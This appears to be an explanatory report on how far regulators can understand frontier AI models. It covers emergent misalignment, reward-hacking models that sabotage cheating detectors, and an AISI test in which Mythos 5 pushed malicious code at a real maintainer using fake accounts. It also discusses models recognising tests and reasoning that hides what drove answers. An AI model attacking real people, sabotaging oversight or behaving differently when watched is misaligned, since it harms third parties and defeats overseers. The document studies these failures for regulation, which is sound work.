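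The gain in finding vulnerabilities is much less clear, because no benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI looked instead at the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations were also searching much harder, and we can't tell how much of the increase came from the model's skill. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI suspects that the model's real advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

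People expected AI models to get better at hacking, but outsiders did not know how big the jump would be with Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's estimate came two months after the announcement. The jump was also harder to judge because some testers had used an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and sceptics concluded that the model was nothing special. The Office's applicant reports a similar surprise, so officials should ask which skill jumped, in which version, and how much the developer spent looking for flaws.

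Pre-training loss, a more basic measure, also departed from its trend in 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *p* to the fragment that comes next, the loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over many fragments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the typical probability of the correct fragment rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according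 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Outsiders can only guess at the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once. Consistent with this, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the sample of code was small and that a change in how models split text into fragments may have affected the figures. OpenAI could probably settle much of the argument from its own records.

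Even developers can't determine a model's abilities from its loss curve. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Techkoll reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also found that large-scale reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good outputs, greatly improved capability with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's loss shows a break that does not appear in two broad indices of capability. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, which loss does not measure.

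### Whether sudden abilities are real

Some researchers think that abilities that seem to appear suddenly are mostly products of how people score tests. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump.

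A sum with an eight-digit answer illustrates their argument. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^8. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.4% to 6% to 43%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, the jump became a smooth curve. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

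This does not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold, even when the scoring is continuous. The scale of a measure can also mislead. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a forum post, compares Epoch AI's general index to an IQ scale, on which equal steps need not represent equal amounts of ability, and suggests that two indices may show the same acceleration because they share a flaw. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

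The seven months by which Mythos Preview beat its trend therefore depend partly on how Epoch AI built the index, while the count of three completed attacks out of ten does not. Regulators have good reason to care about all-or-nothing scores, because an attacker who nearly breaks into a hospital still has no access. The smooth curve underlying those scores would still give useful warning if someone had chosen the right measure and plotted it before the release.

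### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Training can also produce behavior that nobody asked for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the resulting model's answers were malicious or hostile, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the examples contained the same code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the model trained on them stayed normal. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the change, and its apparent purpose mattered.

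Researchers the team surveyed before publication found the results surprising. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, comparing the model's internal activity before and after such training. One pattern had grown stronger, and in ordinary text it was active mostly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a model altered by the training reduced them. Training the altered model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good conduct.

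*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports the same effect in more realistic training. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. When asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When the researchers stated in the training instructions that the shortcuts were acceptable, the model still took them, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

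The most likely explanation is that a model trained on an act also learns what kind of character would commit it. Developers can now reproduce the effect, find some traces of it inside the model and often reverse it. They still have trouble predicting which harmless-looking sets of examples will cause it. They will notice it only if someone asks the model questions far from the subject of the training.

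### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger relative of Mythos Preview, a standard exercise in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the model ran without the safeguards against hacking used in Anthropic's generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos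 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted across several models.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". If it had simply lacked the facts, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, software periodically condenses the record of a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached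 the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

The model's answers improved as the evidence grew, and after about four additions it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Its conduct did not improve, and it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. The order was clear, but it appeared in the summary rather than in the model's instructions, where developers would normally put it and where it might carry more weight.

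Six of the seven models in this experiment often said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people, and then attacked anyway. The result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that its maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The investigators suspect that training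 gave too much reward for finishing tasks, but they did not have the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

They also ran eight models through 100 invented security challenges in simulation to see how widespread the conduct was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

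| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
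| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked.

AISI had the record of what Mythos 5 did in this incident and full access to its written reasoning, and it could repeat the situation with one fact changed at a time. It still did not know why the model acted against its own judgement. All its evidence came from security exercises, so a hospital that wanted to use Mythos 5 for scheduling could not tell from these results whether the model would do the same there.

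Developers can also not know what their own models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

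### Models that recognise a test

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in AISI's simulations, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models had better inclinations or were better at spotting the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree on which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

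A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that it is being judged. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack in reality, since a model may behave worse when it believes its victims aren't real. Expecting a grade may have the opposite effect and make a model behave better than it would in reality.

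AI models have been growing more aware of when they are being tested for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI investigators explore 19 tests of conduct and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds of test, often because the setting looked fake or the temptation looked planted.

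Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses any awareness it does not write down. METR planted false labels in some of GPT-5's tasks, and the model refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous hacking skills. It rarely mentioned the label in its final output, according to a passage from METR's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Anthropic looked for awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal representations linked to being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests, according to the system card published with its release (2025).

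More realistic tests help. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) placed Gemini models in Google's real research code and gave them chances to pursue goals of their own. The models rarely suspected a test, and did not scheme unless the researchers' prompts gave them a hidden goal or urged them to act more independently. Google could build this test because it owns the code and runs the models on it. An outside regulator would find the test hard to copy, and so may have to give good results on conduct less weight than the scores alone would justify.

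### Where training carries over

Developers want good conduct to spread from the situations they train on to ones they never thought of, and sometimes it does. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a separate test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train them on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

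Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. It raised test scores, but separate audits found no such improvement in the models' conduct. A regulator who saw only the test scores could not have told the two kinds of training apart, although Anthropic could, because it knew what had gone into each.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Yet training on a few thousand examples of bad code can change a model's conduct almost everywhere, an effect known as emergent misalignment. No one yet has a theory that reliably predicts whether training will have narrow or broad effects.

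### What researchers can see inside a model

If a system's behaviour in tests is an uncertain guide, researchers can instead examine the internal representations that produce it. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern of activity that represents one recognisable thing. They often use the same method to find a feature and test what it does.

1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the activity in one of its layers. For each fragment of text, this gives a list of thousands of numbers, *x*.
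2. Single numbers in the list seldom mean anything alone, because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. The researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the list as a sum, *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* is its strength in the present text. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and also penalises using many patterns at once, so only a few are active at any moment.
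3. They collect the passages in which one pattern is strongest and guess what it represents. Then they check the guess against new passages.
4. They strengthen the pattern or switch it off while the model is running, and see whether the output changes as the guess predicts.

The last step is essential because a pattern can track something without affecting the output, just as a thermometer tracks a room's temperature without heating it. OpenAI's researchers used much the same steps to link emergent misalignment to dubious characters. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model had worked out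 the state as an intermediate step.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues found a pattern in the internal representations of three openly available models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Preventing the models from drifting too far from that role cut harmful answers to hostile prompts by roughly half, with little loss of ability. This suggests that some findings about representations could become working safeguards, although this one is only partial.

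These methods explain only a modest part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To trace computations, the researchers replace parts of the original model with a more readable network. A companion paper by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), reports that the substitute for one small model predicted the same next fragment of text as the original about half the time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that even a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work to analyze. A model that operates a computer for days produces millions of words.

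In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers used features found in this way to detect harmful requests, but a much simpler statistical method did better on unfamiliar examples. They later gave work on these features a lower priority. An overseer can use the simpler method to tell that a harmful request is probably present, but it reveals much less about how the model arrives at its answer.

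Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make them easier to study. AISI relied heavily on this reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues call it crucial to understanding the incident. But they also list it among the limitations of their work, because the text comes from the model under investigation and they had no clear way to verify it. A hurried reader of Mythos 5's reasoning might have concluded that its targets were fictional.

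Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, then examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. Written reasoning can still be informative, partly because models are not yet good at changing it when instructed to. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) found that four models succeeded in only 2.9% of cases on unfamiliar tasks, though a small amount of training raised this to 8.8%.

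### Which gaps could close

More access would settle several of these questions for outsiders. AISI could test its suspicion about the training of Mythos 5 if it had Anthropic's records of what that training rewarded. OpenAI's history of training runs would probably show whether two years of delayed research explain the break in its loss. Outsiders who could run older models with the budget that companies spent on Mythos Preview could measure how much of the rise in reported vulnerabilities came from the model and how much from the money. In such cases the developer knows more than the regulator, or could easily find out more, so the regulator can reasonably refuse to accept "nobody knows" as an answer.

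Research might close the gaps in understanding that developers have too. Their scientists cannot yet say which training will have effects beyond its subject, which abilities will come with a given fall in loss, or how a model produces most of its longer outputs. Progress is occasionally fast. OpenAI published an explanation of emergent misalignment about four months after the phenomenon was discovered. More realistic tests could also reduce the uncertainty about evaluation awareness, at least until models get better at recognising those tests too.

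Other gaps may persist. A model in wide use will meet more situations than anyone can test, and nobody is allowed to stage the most dangerous ones for real. Developers also release new models while earlier ones are still being studied. AISI published its findings on Mythos 5 three months after the incident, and by then it was already testing the model's successors. Even a complete account of a model might be too long for a person to follow, a possibility Rost raised about superintelligent officials. How much that would matter depends on whether overseers need to understand a model's mechanism at all.

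The Model Licensing Office can do something about the first of its problems within ninety days. It can demand the training records, the full transcripts and the results for earlier versions, and rerun the security tests on the applicant's older model with the same budget. Its testers could also present the same situation twice, once as a question and once as a task, and compare the model's answer with its action. Any difference would be important to know about, even if the developer's interpretability specialists still can't explain it when the ninety days are up.

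## Choosing a standard of understanding

By the ninetieth day, the Model Licensing Office may know a good deal about what the applicant's model does but very little about why. Whether that is enough for a licence depends on the kind of understanding the Office demands. An assessor can demand mechanistic explanation, reliability, corrective control or containment, or several of them together, because having one does not guarantee having another. A farmer who keeps a bull has similar options. The farmer could study what happens in the bull's brain when it charges (mechanistic explanation), or learn from experience that it charges at dogs but never at people it knows (reliability). A farmer who can do neither might still be able to rope the bull and lead it back whenever it gets loose (corrective control), or build a very good fence (containment).

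### Explaining why the system acts as it does

A mechanistic explanation shows how a system's internal workings produce its behaviour. To test one, the assessor has the specialists predict how the model will respond to an unfamiliar request before anyone runs it. They state whether the model will refuse, which internal representations will cause the refusal, and what the model will do if they suppress those representations. The explanation passes if these predictions are correct across all the work the developer wants to license, including tasks that take days.

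The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard account of opacity in 2009. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that matters for judging its result. Learning can remove this opacity unless human nature makes the knowledge impossible, in which case the process is essentially opaque. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) splits the missing knowledge into access to the steps of a process and the ability to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. Someone who knows a computer's circuits has both for a program that prints "hello world". The owner of a frontier model has access to every step but cannot survey them. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce one fragment of text, and checking one multiplication per second would take a person more than 3,000 years.

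Even then, the checker might not learn much. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that someone could trace each neuron's response to an image, and so predict how a network will classify it, without seeing why the network gets images right. Creel calls the missing knowledge functional transparency, which is knowledge of the rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey lacked it until they ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found unnoticed coding errors. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. Scientists who use balloon-borne telescopes need it because cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the measurements, which reading the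 code would not reveal.

Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the others, and that one may be enough for a given purpose. A regulator may therefore not need every kind. When Claude models broke into real systems because a setup error had connected them to the open internet, investigators needed run transparency to find the error, and a record of the network settings could provide it. Working out why the models carried on requires functional transparency, which is much scarcer.

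Of these standards, only explanation would support forecasts about circumstances unlike any that testers have tried. It also helps where nobody has an independent answer to check against. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who considered using neural networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. The detector registers about 600 million collisions a second, and the physicists save about 100. If the network discarded the interesting ones, the evidence of the mistake would be lost too, so some of the physicists wanted a procedure they could understand.

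Specialists can explain only a modest part of what frontier models do, so a regulator that required a full explanation today would in effect ban them all. Being able to explain something also doesn't give anyone the power to control it, as with volcanologists, who understand eruptions fairly well but have never stopped one. *Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, sets out ten limits to the ideal of transparency and questions whether opening a black box would ever be enough to govern it.

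### Predicting what it will do

The reliability standard requires well-founded predictions of how a system will behave in its intended conditions of use. The developer writes down those conditions and the expected failure rate in advance, and fails the standard if it cannot say what the conditions are. Independent testers then compare the forecast with what happens.

Durán and Formanek defend this standard for computer simulations, which scientists trust although nobody can follow all the steps. They start from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine, which is likely to make a good cup tomorrow too, unlike a bad machine that happened to make one good cup. Goldman does not require people to know that their process is reliable.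 Durán and Formanek add this requirement because scientists argue about their methods all the time. They hold that a researcher can believe a simulation's result without following all its steps, but must be able to give reasons for thinking the simulation reliable.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons, and the applicant's model does badly on most of them. The first is verification, which checks that a program correctly solves the equations behind it, together with validation, which checks its results against the world. A frontier model can be validated, but it has no equations that state what it ought to do, so there is little to verify. The second, robustness analysis, looks for results on which different simulations agree. For example, epidemiologists modelled an outbreak in Italy twice, once by simulating individual people and once by simulating movement between populations.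 Agreement between frontier models is weak evidence because developers train them on much the same text by much the same methods. The third is a history of successful use, but a new release has hardly any. That leaves expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider the weakest source.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects that judging a system by its reliability leaves out responsibility. Modern researchers depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check, so they have to trust them, which involves more than relying on them. A climber is disappointed if a rope breaks, but a colleague who invents data has betrayed the team. When people cross a bridge, they trust its engineers, who understood it and can answer for it. According to Koskinen, nobody can answer for an essentially opaque AI system in this way, because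 even its developers lack the knowledge to take full, informed responsibility. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but don't distinguish trust from reliance or discuss who is responsible.

A developer could promise to pay for any damage, as a dog's owner pays for a bite. This would give the hospitals someone to sue, but the developer could make that promise without knowing enough to vouch that no harm will occur. A regulator can get part of what Koskinen wants by asking people to vouch for less. The head of testing can sign a statement that the test networks resembled the hospitals' own, that nobody trained the model on the test questions, and that the report includes every failure. If any of this is false, that person has betrayed the Office in Koskinen's sense. Different people will need different answers, and *Transparency as Answerability*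 (2026) proposes mapping what information exists, how it flows and what each role can obtain. It deliberately sets aside whether recipients can understand the information, which may be the main problem for a hospital manager with a 400-page test report.

Even well-founded predictions hold only under the conditions they were based on. Tom Brown and colleagues (2018), whose experiment Koskinen describes, designed a small, brightly coloured patch that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else it shows. A classifier that had passed every test on ordinary photographs would still make this mistake. Attackers choose conditions that the testers left out, so a claim that a system is reliable with ordinary users gives a hospital little evidence of how it will perform with hostile ones.

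### Noticing trouble and stopping it

Corrective control requires people to notice when the system goes wrong and step in, but not to foresee what it will do. An assessor can test this by planting a fault without warning the staff and timing their response. Suppose a hospital's AI agent starts copying patient records to an outside address at 1,000 a minute. If the staff take 20 minutes to notice and one minute to shut it down, the agent will copy 21,000 records. Halving the shutdown time would protect 500 of them, while halving the time to notice would protect 10,000. Institutions that advertise an off switch should therefore also say who is watching the system and what they can see.

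This standard is attractive because it covers surprises. For example, a doctor whose patient develops a rash after starting a new drug stops the drug first and looks for the cause afterwards. Corrective control also keeps an institution's decisions open to revision, so a licence granted on poor evidence can be corrected later.

It fails when harm is invisible or permanent. Shutting down a system does not retrieve the copied records, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people hold. Changing the system so that the fault does not recur is even harder without an explanation. After an air crash, investigators use the flight recorders and the reassembled wreckage to trace the damage back to its cause. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that language models make this kind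 of learning much less fruitful. Investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster and still not know which instructions or internal states produced that output. Schliesser adds that nobody has built the equivalent of a flight recorder for these models.

This is a little too gloomy, because investigators can replay a model's decision with one fact changed, as AISI did with Mythos 5, and no one can do that with an aircraft. Schliesser passes on a rule from George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, which would help when a replay does not reveal the cause. If investigators cannot rule out a factor in a crash, that can be reason enough to guard against it in future. A regulator could apply the rule to a suspected training flaw without waiting for proof.

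### Limiting what it can reach

Containment means restricting what a system can reach or affect, for example by denying it internet access or giving it read-only access to a database. To test containment, the assessor lists every account, network and person the system can reach, then pays skilled attackers to try to get past the limits with the model's help.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), concedes that mechanistic understanding "eludes us" and therefore bases his approach on containment and corrective control. He would treat models as companies treat employees with access to sensitive systems, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence without being malicious. A company should assume from the start that the model is compromised. The controls on the model's access must sit outside it, following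 a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Every significant action should leave a record that the model can't alter, and an authorised person should always be able to halt the model mid-task.

Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that customers need not take the developer's word for anything important. The proposal suits Microsoft, which sells companies much of the software they use to manage access and security, but it is still sensible because containment limits the damage a model can do, whatever its tendencies. Nadella also warns against leaving supervision to other models, since a company could end up with opaque models supervised by another opaque model.

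Containment strict enough to prevent all harm would usually prevent the work as well. For example, an agent that cannot reach a hospital's network cannot repair it. A model that can only answer questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers, including attackers who ask how to break in. Containment also depends on knowing how capable the model is, and the Office's applicant has just turned out to be far better at finding security flaws than anyone expected. Nadella is writing for companies that control their own computers, but a regulator that licenses a model for general use has to rely on thousands of customers to contain it, and some of them are hospitals running old software.

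### What medicine, banking and European law demand

Regulators in other fields accept a good deal of ignorance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. London argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, checking that a treatment works can matter more than explaining it. In the 1980s, for example, heart specialists gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors on the reasonable theory that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

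Medicine thus depends on reliability, backed by corrective control, since regulators can withdraw a drug that proves harmful. The comparison supports licensing a model that nobody can explain, but only if someone has tested it about as rigorously as a drug. It also assumes that the model in use is the one that was tested, as is the case with a drug, but a developer can alter a model overnight.

American bank supervisors have thought about opaque models for longer than most. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It treats "effective challenge" as part of sound practice, meaning that objective experts criticise a model throughout its life and get it changed where necessary. These experts must be competent enough to find faults, independent enough to remain objective, and influential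 enough in the bank that others act on their findings. A regulator could adopt these conditions almost word for word, because even very skilled testers cannot protect anyone if the director ignores them.

Challenging a model does not always require understanding its mechanism. The guidance lets banks judge whether a model is conceptually sound by comparing it with other models when examining its theory is impractical. Banks should also compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. If a bank urgently needs a model before these checks are complete, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely, using containment and corrective control to make up for weak evidence of reliability.

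The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that ignoring it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, which leaves out every frontier model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which also supervises banks, has a separate framework for its examiners. That framework covers what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, and has sections on human control, testing and independent challenge (OCC, 2026).

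The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to understand. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to spot anomalies, avoid relying on the system too much, override its output and stop it. In practice this combines reliability with corrective control. A radiologist who knows that a tool often misreads children's scans could meet the standard without knowing why it does so.

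This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the article will cover a frontier model only if it is part of a high-risk system.

### Whether demanding more is a double standard

A developer might reasonably ask why a regulator should demand more understanding of AI than governments demand of anything else they control. In 1854 the parish authorities in Soho removed the handle of a water pump during a cholera outbreak, long before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease. Central banks set interest rates for economies that regularly surprise them. Nobody can read the minds of the judges and officials we give power over other people. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019)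 make this last point about automated decisions, arguing, in Koskinen's summary, that people demand more transparency from machines than any human decision-maker could provide.

Schliesser's essay gives the objection some history, although Schliesser does not accuse anyone of a double standard. Rousseau observed that rulers need officials because they can't be everywhere at once. The officials do things the ruler cannot follow, so the state appoints auditors and inspectors, and courts to settle the facts. Each of these is partly opaque too. Schliesser considers managing such ignorance a defining part of government since the eighteenth century. On this view, language models worsen an old problem rather than create a new kind.

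The comparison with citizens is the weakest part of the objection. A state's right to govern people has never depended on understanding their minds, and most of us would be alarmed by a government that tried to. Our ignorance of one another partly protects us. Nobody has yet shown that a model has a comparable claim to privacy, so a regulator that can learn more about a model has no similar reason not to.

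Defenders of a higher standard also point out that people share a psychology. A ward manager who has never met the new nurse knows that the nurse gets tired and would hesitate to hurt a patient. Overseers can assume much less about a model. Mythos 5 could recognise, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and then carry on attacking. People also act against their better judgement, but we have spent our lives learning to guess when they will.

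People can also answer for what they do, even if they explain themselves inaccurately, as the research on bail judges showed. A judge is answerable because others can question them, overturn their rulings and end their career, and because the judge cares about these consequences. In United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala grants that human institutions have always been opaque, but argues that a persistent enough person can get a flawed human judgement overturned. Ordinary appeals can't keep up with a system that makes millions of decisions a day. Marwala suggests using AI to scrutinise AI, which would help with the volume but risks producing Nadella's nested black boxes.

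Koskinen's answer to Zerilli and colleagues concerns only science. A chemist may get an idea in a dream, but other chemists will accept it only on public evidence independent of the dream. A claim from an opaque AI system may have no such evidence. The Office's finding that a model cannot break into a hospital is a similar factual claim. It needs public grounds, which neither the developer's confidence nor the model's own statements provide. Properly conducted tests can provide them without explaining how the model works. The argument from answerability therefore supports demanding good tests and a person who will answer for them, but not a full explanation.

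A more practical difference is how quickly models change. A reader who works in operations research replied to Schliesser that companies can alter a model's training, or the software around it, and so change its results without warning users. Viruses also change quickly, and health authorities revise the flu vaccine every year. A regulator can similarly license one version of a model for a limited period and require new tests after each substantial change. Such changes are more dangerous at scale, because a bad update to a widely used model reaches every customer at once, while a new clerk's bad habit harms only the hospital that hired them.

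The biggest problem with the comparison is that a model may react to the test itself. Unlike cholera, people and companies can change their behaviour when they are inspected. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Governments deal with this by making unannounced visits, listening to informants and examining years of ordinary conduct. Patients in drug trials may similarly feel better because they think they are being treated, so researchers hide who received the drug. A new model has no past conduct to examine and no colleagues to question, and tests are becoming harder to hide from models.

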